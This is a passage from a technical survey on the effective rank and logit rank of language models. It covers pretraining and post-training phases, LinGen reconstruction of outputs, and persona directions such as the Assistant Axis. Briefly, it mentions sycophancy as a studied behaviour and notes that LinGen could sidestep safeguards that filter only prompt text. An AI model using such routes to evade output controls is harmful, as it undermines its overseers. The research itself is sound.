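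The participation ratio and RankMe can differ far more than this, because the participation ratio squares the shares, which nearly erases small ones. If one direction has half the variance and 1,000 others divide the rest equally, the participation ratio is 4 and RankMe is 63, while 801 directions are needed to reach 90% of the variance. Some researchers also apply the entropy formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This makes the shares more even, which raises the result in the four-direction example from 3.4 to 3.8.

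The spectra of language models tend to follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, so the decay rate $\alpha$ can also summarise them. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. A larger $\alpha$ means a lower effective rank. Unlike RankMe, $\alpha$ does not depend on the hidden width. For example, a spectrum with $\alpha = 1$ gives a RankMe of about 280 at a width of 2,048 and about 430 at a width of 4,096.

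### The bias from small samples

A small sample makes the measured participation ratio too low. Suppose that all $P$ hidden states in a sample have the same squared length $T$ after centring. The sum of the eigenvalues is then $T$, and the sum of their squares is the average squared dot product over all pairs of states. For two different states this averages $T^2/D$, where $D$ is the true participation ratio. But one in every $P$ pairs is a state paired with itself, which has a squared dot product of $T^2$. These self-pairs increase the sum of squares, which is the denominator of the participation ratio, so the measured value is roughly $1/(1/P + 1/D)$. If the true value is 50, a sample of 100 inputs gives about 33 and a sample of 1,000 gives about 48.

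Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general version for recordings that also sample only $Q$ of the available neurons:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

The correction drops every term in which the same input or neuron appears twice where the formula requires two different ones. This removes the bias from the numerator and the denominator, but their ratio is still slightly biased. In simulated data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. The predicted uncorrected estimate for 200 inputs and 100 neurons is only about 29.

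A researcher can record a language model's whole hidden state, so only the number of inputs matters. Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards.

The correction assumes that the inputs are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a passage are not. It also applies only to the participation ratio, so users of RankMe have to take a large sample and check that the result stays the same when they change the sample size.

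### Collapse, expansion and compression in pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied RankMe and the decay rate to public checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens through the model and kept the last token's hidden state at the last layer. This gave them about three times as many points as the largest model's hidden state has dimensions.

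The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but effective rank went through three phases. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, and an OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from this period produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell in the "compression-seeking" phase as variance concentrated in the leading directions. In OLMo-2 7B, it later rose and fell somewhat further. The pattern held for other layers, text collections, sample sizes and passage lengths.

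To link the phases to what the models had learned, the researchers compared Pythia with an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text, and predicts the next token from how often each token followed that run. On TriviaQA trivia questions, the run was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases, so the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers mostly measures memory for short word sequences. This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

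Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science quiz, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation measure levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short sequences while their representations expand and long-range dependencies while they compress. The claim about long-range dependencies has weaker support than the one about short sequences. Answering a trivia question without a reference text requires recalling a fact, so the late rise could also be due to models learning rare facts late.

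Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe (−0.62 to −0.89) and positively with the decay rate (0.54 to 0.84). The reported $p$-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if the checkpoints of one training run were independent. Any two quantities that drift during training will be correlated in this way, and the researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational.

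### Why expansion might turn into compression

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model small enough to analyse. The model multiplies its input by one matrix to get a short feature vector, then multiplies that by a second to get logits. It learns by gradient descent on the next-token loss. Frequent tokens dominate the early updates, so the model separates them first, and the main directions of the features and the output weights line up. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about frequent tokens, which raises the effective rank. The model separates rare tokens last. By then it has no unused directions, so it encodes them mostly along directions that are already strong, and the effective rank falls.

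Compression occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than tokens. Both conditions hold for real language models. When the researchers removed either condition, effective rank kept growing. With a squared-error loss, it grew and quickly levelled off.

The paper proves less about the last phase than its simulation shows. It proves that each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size. That alone would not change their relative sizes, since two directions that both grow by 10% keep the same ratio. Compression also requires the stronger direction to grow by a larger percentage, which happened in the simulation but does not follow from the theorem. The proof further assumes that learning one example never affects the output for another. The toy model therefore shows that an ordinary loss and skewed data can be enough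 to produce the phases, but not that they are what causes the phases in a transformer.

### What happens without the leading directions

A low effective rank invites the conclusion that a model relies on only a few directions. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the directions with the most variance, or by keeping only those, and measuring accuracy on SciQ:

| Model | Intact | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 |
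|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.953 | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. With only the top ten directions, all these models did worse than that, and with the top fifty they did only slightly better. Removing the same directions made almost no difference.

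Keeping only ten directions is a much more severe change than removing ten, because it discards thousands. Any ten directions might fail on their own, and a control with ten random ones would show whether the leading ones are unusually poor. The result still rules out treating the leading directions as a summary of the model, because they are not sufficient for this task and the model can do it with all ten removed.

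The variance along a direction is a poor guide to how much the model uses it, because the next step of the computation can amplify a small signal. Suppose the hidden states that the final matrix turns into logits have equal variance along ten directions, so the participation ratio and RankMe are both ten. If we shrink the hidden states tenfold along nine of those directions and multiply the matching weights in the final matrix by ten, every logit stays the same, but the participation ratio falls to 1.2 and RankMe to 1.6.

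Finding the directions behind a particular behaviour therefore requires labelled examples as well as a spectrum. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, a study of repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). They checked their high-variance directions against the Fisher direction, $\Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, which takes the difference between the average states with and without the behaviour and gives more weight to directions that vary little within each group.

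### Later evidence on the phases

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a similar early pattern with a different measure. They computed the participation ratio of token representations within a single document, for 96 long documents, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. It fell at first and then rose, as effective rank did in the collapse and expansion phases. Because they compared tokens within one document rather than last tokens across documents, the agreement makes those two phases more credible. However, it does not extend to a new model family, since Li and colleagues had already examined Pythia models.

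Eight fully trained models from five other architecture families, with hidden widths from 1,536 to 5,120, settled near 117 directions per document in their later layers. The final Pythia-1.4B checkpoint settled near 27, but its inputs were shorter, so the two values are not comparable. Song and colleagues discarded the first few tokens of each document and any token with a hidden state of exceptionally large norm, because a few such tokens can dominate the variance.

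They also measured 156 untrained networks. The hidden states usually drifted with depth towards very few directions or very many, depending on the scale of the random starting weights. The size of the first collapse in pretraining may therefore depend partly on how the developers initialised the model.

Effective rank does not seem to be a reliable sign of model quality. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. The effective rank of last-layer hidden states had a correlation of 0.773 with loss, so a higher rank seemed to go with worse prediction, but removing the linear effects of model size and training tokens reduced the correlation to −0.008. The effective rank of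 the hidden states also showed no consistent trend as the number of training tokens grew.

This undermines the use of effective rank to choose between models. It does not refute the three phases, because Kulkarni and colleagues compared different models while Li and colleagues followed each model over time. It also suggests caution about correlations within one run, where the amount of training could also drive both quantities.

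Most of the study concerns the final matrix, which produces the logits. Its effective rank depended strongly on the training settings. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the rank without reliably improving the loss. Earlier work had attributed the decline of very small Pythia models late in training to a low rank in this matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a close copy of Pythia-14M with a different arrangement of attention, and its rank did not collapse, nor did its loss get worse. When they used less data and smaller batches, the rank fell substantially but the loss still did not get worse, so a low rank in this matrix is not enough to cause the decline.

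### Opposite changes in post-training

Li and colleagues also followed effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B, which takes Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and RLVR. RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They suggest that it rose during DPO because the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell a good example from a bad one. Contrastive losses are known to raise the effective rank of image models.

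They connect the rise during SFT to overfitting. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on either of two sets of conversations, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm. With more pretraining, the versions fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH had lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations, but the same or slightly higher loss on AlpacaFarm. Their win rate against the AlpacaFarm versions, as scored by a judge model, fell from 14% to 9%. The choice of fine-tuning data thus mattered more for later checkpoints. These checkpoints had a higher effective rank but had also trained for longer, and the experiment cannot show which explains the difference.

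The fall in effective rank during RLVR came with a narrower range of solutions. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than its DPO predecessor on a set of competition maths problems with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. This is consistent with compression limiting exploration, but no one changed the effective rank directly to test this. RLVR came last in this pipeline, so its effect might also depend on the earlier stages. The Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR could be used to check.

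Other studies agree that SFT and reinforcement learning change representations differently, but they measure something that effective rank misses. Rotating a cloud of points leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so a model could move to entirely new directions without any change in RankMe. To detect such a move, Wang and colleagues compare the subspaces before and after training. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two $r$-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

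$$S = \frac{1}{r}\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. SFT substantially moved the subspaces associated with repetition and sycophancy, whereas training on rewards mostly kept them and changed how the model used them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Qwen models. SFT introduced many features specific to the fine-tuned model and abandoned many of the base model's, while reinforcement learning did little of either.

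### Old inputs, new inputs and repeated runs

Fine-tuning can lower effective rank, and the size of the change depends on which inputs we measure. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series such as hourly measurements. The model's effective rank, averaged over all 28 layers, fell from about 50 to 27 on the new numerical inputs and from about 165 to 25 on ordinary text. The model also became much worse at predicting text.

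Effective rank also changed differently across layers, which the average doesn't show. On time series, it fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones, roughly layers 8 to 17. In a model with the same architecture but random starting weights, effective rank fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps, in all layers together. This model eventually produced competitive forecasts too, so models with quite different effective ranks can do the same task.

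This retraining replaced language with another kind of data and used a different loss, so it doesn't contradict the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues saw during SFT for instruction following. The two results show that fine-tuning doesn't always raise effective rank. A study of post-training should measure effective rank on the same sets of old and new inputs before and after each stage, and report individual layers as well as their average.

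A study should also repeat the training with different random seeds. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B and compared which pairs of internal features were active together. On a scale from 0 to 1, SFT moved this pattern 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model, while two SFT runs differed from each other by 0.034 to 0.038. The effect of SFT was clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the effect of DPO was close to that variation, and the effect of a short run of reinforcement learning was within it.

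If the base model were no different from one more run, each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Chen and colleagues show that, on this assumption alone, $k$ repeats cannot guarantee a $p$-value below $1/(k+1)$, or 0.2 for four repeats, however large the effect looks. They did not measure effective rank, so its variation between runs could be smaller or larger than the variation they measured. The Tülu curves follow a single sequence of training runs, and checkpoints from the same run cannot serve as repeats because they share a random seed and data order.

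## Testing whether outputs can be rebuilt from a few underlying factors

Every count of directions so far depends on how a model stores information, so rescaling the hidden states can change the count without changing any logit. Counting the factors behind the outputs avoids this problem because it uses only the output probabilities. Two models that give the same probabilities therefore get the same count, and the method works for any architecture.

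### The softmax bottleneck

The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of a table of next-token logits to the hidden width, $D$. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator from every entry in that row, which can raise the rank by at most one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that a table of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most $D+1$.

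*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treats this limit as a weakness. If the table of a language's true log-probabilities has rank above $D+1$, a model of width $D$ must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. The paper hypothesizes that the rank for natural language is this high.

The bottleneck created by a narrow hidden state can still allow any token to be the most likely, even at a width of two. Suppose four tokens sit at the compass points of a circle, and each token's logit is the dot product of its position with the hidden state. A hidden state pointing north makes "north" the most likely token, and lengthening the hidden state brings that token's probability as close to 1 as we like. But the logits of "north" and "south" always add up to zero, as do those of "east" and "west", so no hidden state can make "north" and "south" the two most likely tokens. The bottleneck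 therefore need not affect greedy decoding, but it can affect sampling.

The bottleneck does not apply to longer continuations, as the earlier example with two prompts showed. Each continuation can use a different set of $D$ directions, so $k$ continuations allow a rank of up to $kD$. With 10,000 prompts and a hidden width of 2,048, five continuations are enough to remove the limit.

### The extended logit matrix

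Golowich and colleagues call the prompts "histories" and the continuations "futures". They first centre the logits, which makes them average zero over the vocabulary $\Sigma$:

$$L(z \mid y) = \log P(z\mid y) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\log P(z'\mid y).$$

In the extended logit matrix, the entry for history $h$, future $f$ and next token $z$ is $L(z \mid hf)$, the centred logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$. If the futures include every string up to some length, the row for a history contains enough information to generate a continuation of that length.

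In this invented example, the vocabulary has two tokens, "good" and "bad", and the histories are three film reviews. The two tokens' centred logits are always equal and opposite, so the table below lists only those for "good".

| History | "The film was" | "The sequel was" | "Its rival was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing review | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hostile review | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixed review | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

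The third row is the average of the first two, so the rank is two. Anyone who knows the model's predictions after the glowing and hostile reviews can work out its predictions after the mixed one without running the model.

The same averaging fails for probabilities. After "The sequel was", the probability of "good" is 0.88 for the glowing review and 0.50 for the hostile one, which average 0.69, but it is 0.73 for the mixed one. The difference is much larger in real models. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that a long continuation with a reasonable probability after one prompt has almost none after another. The rows of a probability table therefore put most of their probability on different continuations, and no row is close to a weighted sum of others.

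### Sampling the matrix

The full matrix has a row for every possible prompt, so researchers can only measure samples of it. Golowich and colleagues did this for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 1B, Gemma 1B and Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. Their main procedure had five steps:

1. Cut one fragment from each of about 20,000 Wikipedia passages. Half the fragments become histories of 50 to 200 characters, and the other half become futures of up to 150 characters.
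2. Join every history to every future, which gives about 100 million contexts, and compute the next-token logits for each.
3. For each future, keep only the 50 tokens that the model finds likeliest after that future alone. Keeping the whole vocabulary would mean storing about $10^{13}$ numbers.
4. Compute the singular values of the resulting matrix.
5. Replace the matrix with its best approximation of rank $r$, turn both versions into probabilities and compare them.

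Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results. However, a history can make a new token likely, such as the name of someone the history mentions. The main selection would often leave that token out, because the selection depends only on the future.

The histories and futures come from different passages, so nearly every context joins two unrelated texts. When half a sentence about an airfield is followed by half a sentence about a chaplain, the next token probably depends mostly on the second half. If the history had no influence, every row would be the same and the rank would be one. Natural continuations, where the history matters more, might need more factors than this experiment suggests.

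### Singular values and the threshold of one half

The singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered from the largest singular value $\sigma_i$ to the smallest. The $i$-th term contributes $\sigma_i^2$ to the sum of the original matrix's squared entries. Keeping the first $r$ terms gives the rank-$r$ approximation with the smallest squared error.

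The singular values roughly followed a power law, $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$ is half the decay rate used earlier for eigenvalues, which behave like squared singular values.) After truncation, the remaining squared error is proportional to

$$\sum_{i>r} i^{-2\beta}.$$

For an infinitely large matrix, this sum is finite only if $\beta > 1/2$. The share of squared error left at rank $r$ is then roughly $r^{-(2\beta-1)}$, however many rows we add. When $\beta < 1/2$, there are so many small singular values that their combined contribution is never negligible, and the rank needed grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

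The table gives the exponents that Golowich and colleagues fitted on Wikipedia text. The last column shows the approximate rank that would leave 10% of the squared total unexplained if each power law continued to hold for a matrix of unlimited size.

| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Rank for 10% squared error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0.536 | 40 trillion |
| OLMo 1B | 0.561 | 90 million |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.563 | 50 million |
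| Gemma 1B | 0.565 | 30 million |
| Llama 1B | 0.573 | 4 million |
| OLMo 1B, untrained | 0.374 | no fixed rank |

All the trained models have exponents above the threshold of one half, while the untrained model's is below it. At the untrained model's exponent, leaving only 10% unexplained would take about two thirds of all the directions, whatever the size of the matrix. A matrix of independent random numbers would be even harder to compress, because its singular values are all of similar size. OLMo 1B's exponent also stayed above one half on four other kinds of text, ranging from 0.539 for web pages to 0.598 for scientific papers.

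Golowich and colleagues conclude that, above the threshold, a constant rank is enough for any fixed level of error. An appendix states the result precisely. If the exponent exceeds one half, some matrix $A$ of rank $r$ satisfies

$$\lVert L-A\rVert_F \le \lVert L\rVert_F\cdot O\!\left(r^{\frac12-\beta}\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Squaring both sides gives the rate used in the table, so the theorem and the extrapolation agree.

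The theorem is correct, but the constant rank can be very large. For OLMo 7B, $2\beta-1$ is 0.072, so multiplying the rank by a thousand removes only 39% of the remaining squared error. Reducing the error in the norm to 10% (1% squared error) requires a rank of more than $10^{27}$.

These ranks assume that the power law holds from the first singular value onwards, but the researchers left the largest one out of their fit, and it may be well above the fitted line. The 50 most likely tokens after a future will usually have logits far above the vocabulary average whatever the history, and a single direction could capture much of that difference. If the largest singular value accounted for half of the sum of the squared singular values, OLMo 7B would need a rank of about three billion instead of 40 trillion. If it accounted for 90%, a rank of one would be enough. But such an approximation would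 mostly reproduce what the model predicts from the futures alone, so it would tell us little about how many factors are needed to describe a history.

The extrapolation could also fail in the other direction, because the fitted exponent tended to fall slightly as the researchers enlarged the matrix, possibly because the first few singular values then had less influence on the fit. OLMo 7B is only 0.036 above the threshold, so a modest further fall would remove the guarantee. The singular values show that training creates structure, but not that a small, fixed number of factors produces a model's outputs. A power law also has no natural cut-off, so these results neither support nor rule out the roughly one thousand dimensions that Africa and Irving hope to find.

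### Prediction error at ranks from 5 to 500

Squared error treats every logit alike, but a model's behaviour depends mainly on the likely tokens. Suppose an approximation makes one logit too large by 1. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the predictions change noticeably. If its probability is 0.001, they hardly change. Golowich and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities $p$ and the approximate ones $q$:

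$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.12 for the likely token and 0.0007 for the unlikely one, although the squared error is the same in both cases. A divergence of 0.1 means that, on a geometric average, $q$ assigns about 10% less probability than $p$ does to tokens drawn from $p$.

The researchers averaged the KL divergence over all history-future pairs, for ranks from 5 to 500. For one context, this divergence is at most half the squared error in the logits, but it can be small even when the squared error is large.

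For OLMo 7B, the average divergence was a few tenths or less, and it fell as a power of the rank. It was lower than for a baseline that used the model's predictions given only the future, without the history. The power law was similar for matrices ranging from one sixteenth of the entries to all of them. This evidence is more practical than the constant-rank theorem because it comes from measuring predictions directly, at ranks a computer can handle. However, it covers only the 50 selected tokens, and a sixteenfold range of matrix sizes is tiny compared with the number of possible prompts.

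Adding more factors reduces the error slowly. In the later paper, Golowich and colleagues measured the average absolute error in the logits of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using histories and futures the model had generated. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore removes about 37% of the error, and halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank.

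A claim that a model's outputs have low rank should come with the reconstruction error at a stated rank for matrices of several sizes, and with the error of a baseline that ignores the prompt. Without that baseline, a reader cannot tell whether the factors describe the prompts or only the text that follows them.

### Low rank during pretraining

Golowich and colleagues repeated the KL measurement at checkpoints of OLMo 1B, using about 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining, then rose slowly to its final value. In the untrained model, the error also fell as the rank increased, but the curve changed with the size of the matrix, so the error might fall less with larger samples.

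The model's outputs become low rank early in training, and later training makes them slightly harder to approximate. This sequence resembles the collapse and then expansion that Li and colleagues saw in hidden states. But the KL results show no counterpart to the later compression phase, and nobody has tested whether the same process causes both patterns.

### Shared relationships between prompts

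If a matrix has low rank, many weighted sums of its rows equal zero. In the film example, the glowing row plus the hostile row minus twice the mixed row is zero for every future. This relationship could reflect something about the three reviews, or it could be an accident of the chosen futures and model.

As a first check, Golowich and colleagues matched each history to the other history whose row was closest to its own. A passage about an airfield in Nigeria was closest to one about an airport in Canada, and a passage about a school chaplain in Australia was closest to one about a board member of a Christian association in New Zealand. Not every pair made sense. For example, a fragment on airline deregulation was closest to one on Green parties.

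As a test, they then shuffled the tokens of all the futures together to make nonsense futures. For both the real and the nonsense futures, they took the best rank-$r$ approximation and found the $r$-dimensional subspace spanned by its columns. They compared the subspaces by the angles between them, because two approximations with the same column space have exactly the same linear relationships between rows.

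At ranks from 10 to 322, many of the angles were close to zero. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 histories, two random subspaces of dimension 322 would have an average squared cosine of only about 0.03. A relationship that holds for nonsense futures therefore usually holds approximately for real ones too.

Column spaces also overlapped well beyond chance for every pair of the five trained models, including those that paired a transformer with Mamba. Overlap with the untrained model was only slightly above chance, and perhaps exceeded it because even random weights give similar outputs for similar inputs. Some of the relationships must therefore come from the texts, or from what all the models learned about them. One explanation of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait, also involves links of this kind between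 unrelated texts.

### Combining outputs from unrelated prompts

The relationships make it possible to approximate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for others. Golowich and colleagues call their method LinGen. They first find weights $v_h$ that make the weighted sum of many histories' rows as close as possible to the target prompt's row. To generate text, they append the response so far to every history, compute the next-token logits for each and sample from

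$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_h v_h L_h\Big),$$

where $L_h$ is the vector of logits for history $h$. They then add the sampled token to the response and repeat.

The test used OLMo 1B and 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, with five 15-token continuations generated for each prompt. In one version, the histories were other Wikipedia fragments. In the other, the tokens were shuffled among all the histories, and likewise among the futures used to find the weights. The table shows the KL divergence from the real model, summed over the 15 tokens.

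| Method | Wikipedia histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen, with weights from the first next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| The same model, seeing only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier checkpoint of the model | 6.46 | 6.55 |

LinGen's divergence is about 0.19 per token with Wikipedia histories and 0.33 with shuffled ones. The second row shows why the extended matrix helps. Weights that match only the next token predict it well, but the generated text soon drifts from what the model would have written.

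With shuffled histories, the output was often clumsy but still related to the target. One continuation of the start of an article about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, mentioned broadcasting to Tulsa, in the same state. The model's input during generation was only scrambled text followed by the continuation so far.

This experiment shows that the target's row lies close to the span of the other rows, and that weights found on one set of futures work on new text. It is only limited evidence for a small number of factors, because LinGen used 40,000 histories, each with its own weight, and the method does not limit the rank to a few hundred.

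Finding the weights also required running the model on the target prompt followed by each of 10,000 futures, so the procedure as a whole still uses the target prompt even though the generation step does not. The researchers expect that a second model could supply the weights, which is plausible given the overlap between models, but they left this to later work. They also suggest that a safeguard that filters only prompt text may not fully control what a model can produce.

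### An equivalent recurrent model

A model has logit rank $d$ if none of its extended logit matrices, for any choice of histories and futures, has a rank above $d$. Golowich and colleagues prove that for texts of a fixed length this amounts to a simple kind of recurrent model. The recurrent model keeps a state $x$ of $d$ numbers and generates text by

$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}.$$

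A matrix $B_t$ turns the state into logits, and the sampled token selects the matrix $A_{z_t,t}$ that updates the state. Both matrices may depend on the position in the text. Everything except the softmax is linear. This model is called a time-varying input-switched affine network, or ISAN.

To prove one direction, let $x_h$ be the state after history $h$. Reading a future $f$ multiplies this state by a fixed series of matrices, so the logits after $h$ and $f$ equal $x_h$ multiplied by a matrix that depends only on $f$. The table is therefore the product of a matrix with $d$ columns, which holds the states, and a matrix with $d$ rows, so its rank is at most $d$. The argument requires centred logits because the logarithm of the softmax denominator is not a linear function of the state.

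For the other direction, suppose the rank is $d$. At each length, we can choose $d$ histories so that every other history's row is a weighted sum of theirs. A history's state is its list of weights on those $d$ rows. For example, the mixed review has weights of one half and one half. Adding a token to each chosen history gives $d$ longer histories, and their rows are weighted sums of the rows chosen for the next length. Those weights form the matrix for that token.

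A few dimensions can be enough for a task that looks complicated. For example, a recurrent model can write $n$ random bits and then repeat them almost perfectly with $n+1$ dimensions, one for each bit and one that stays constant. The table of probabilities for this task has rank $2^n$, because each of the $2^n$ strings has a different correct continuation. For 20 bits, the model uses 21 dimensions, while the table has a rank of more than a million.

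The theorem requires an exact rank, but the experiments found only an approximate one. A recurrent model with 500 dimensions therefore might not write like OLMo, because a small error in its state affects every later token and can grow as the model generates more text.

### Learning a model from its logits

A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from its text. Suppose a model writes random bits, then a final bit that records whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The model flips this final bit with some fixed probability. A recurrent model needs only two dimensions to write such text, because it only has to track whether the number of ones in the subset so far is odd or even. But finding the secret subset from examples is the "noisy parity" problem, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve.

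Golowich and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the learner more access, letting it submit any sequence of tokens and receive the logits of every possible next token. For a model of exact logit rank $d$, they give an algorithm that learns a close copy. Its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with $d$, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy.

The later paper, by Golowich and colleagues, extends the guarantee to models of approximately low rank. The algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a set of test futures for each position. It generates text by combining the basis histories, then checks its predictions against the real model's logits on fresh continuations. When it finds a future where the two differ, it adds that future to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the test set had not covered, and each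 position has only about $d$ directions, so the process must end after a limited number of failures.

A simple version of this would still fail on long texts, because the weights could grow by a factor of about $d$ with every token. The algorithm instead solves for the weights at all positions together and keeps each one below a fixed size.

The guarantee assumes that a low-rank matrix closely matches the logits on average, over contexts made by joining the beginning of one sampled text to part of another. The error at rank $d$ has to be as small as $1/d^C$ for some large constant $C$, but in OLMo 2 it fell as about $1/d^{0.1}$. Even with $C = 1$, a tenfold increase in rank would have to remove 90% of the error, and in the experiment it removed about 21%. The paper acknowledges this gap but describes the result as a guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models.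 That description is too strong, since none of the measured models meets the condition.

The method can still produce readable text without the guarantee. The researchers ran a simplified version with a rank of 4,000 on TinyStories-8M, a very small language model. One of the resulting stories began "Once upon a time, there was a baby bear" and soon described the bear looking down the newspaper.

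## Finding the main directions of a model's character

Researchers who study a model's character prompt it to behave in ways they can name, then look for the directions in its hidden states that separate those behaviours. By contrast, nothing in a table of logits links its factors to behaviour that a person would recognise.

### From 275 roles to a few components

Lu and colleagues mapped persona space in three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure had five steps:

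1. Write 275 roles, five system prompts for each role (instructions placed before the conversation) and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. One question asks for a view of people who take credit for others' work. Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write the roles and prompts.
2. Have the model answer every question under every system prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
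3. Use another language model as a judge to sort the responses. A model "fully" plays a role if it never mentions being an AI, and "somewhat" plays it if it shows some of the role's attributes but still identifies as an AI. Discard the other responses.
4. Average the middle-layer hidden states over the responses in each group, leaving out groups with fewer than ten. One role can therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".
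5. Subtract the mean of all the vectors and find their principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

The table shows how many components covered 70% of the variance.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for roles | Components for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The last column comes from a second run that used 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", instead of roles. Each trait vector is the average hidden state under prompts that encourage the trait, minus the average under prompts that discourage it. Llama has the fewest role vectors but needs the most components, so the number of vectors does not explain the differences between models.

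### The Assistant Axis

The first component was much the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard and the ghost lay at one end, and roles such as evaluator and consultant lay at the other. The roles' positions along this component had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models.

The researchers collected another 1,200 responses without assigning a role, to locate the model's default character, the Assistant, on each of the top ten components. They rescaled each component so that the most extreme roles lay at 0 and 1. The Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from both ends of each of the others. The first component therefore seems to measure how much a character resembles the Assistant.

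The later components agree less well across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective characters, such as the swarm and the hive, to individual ones, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to the other models' third components.

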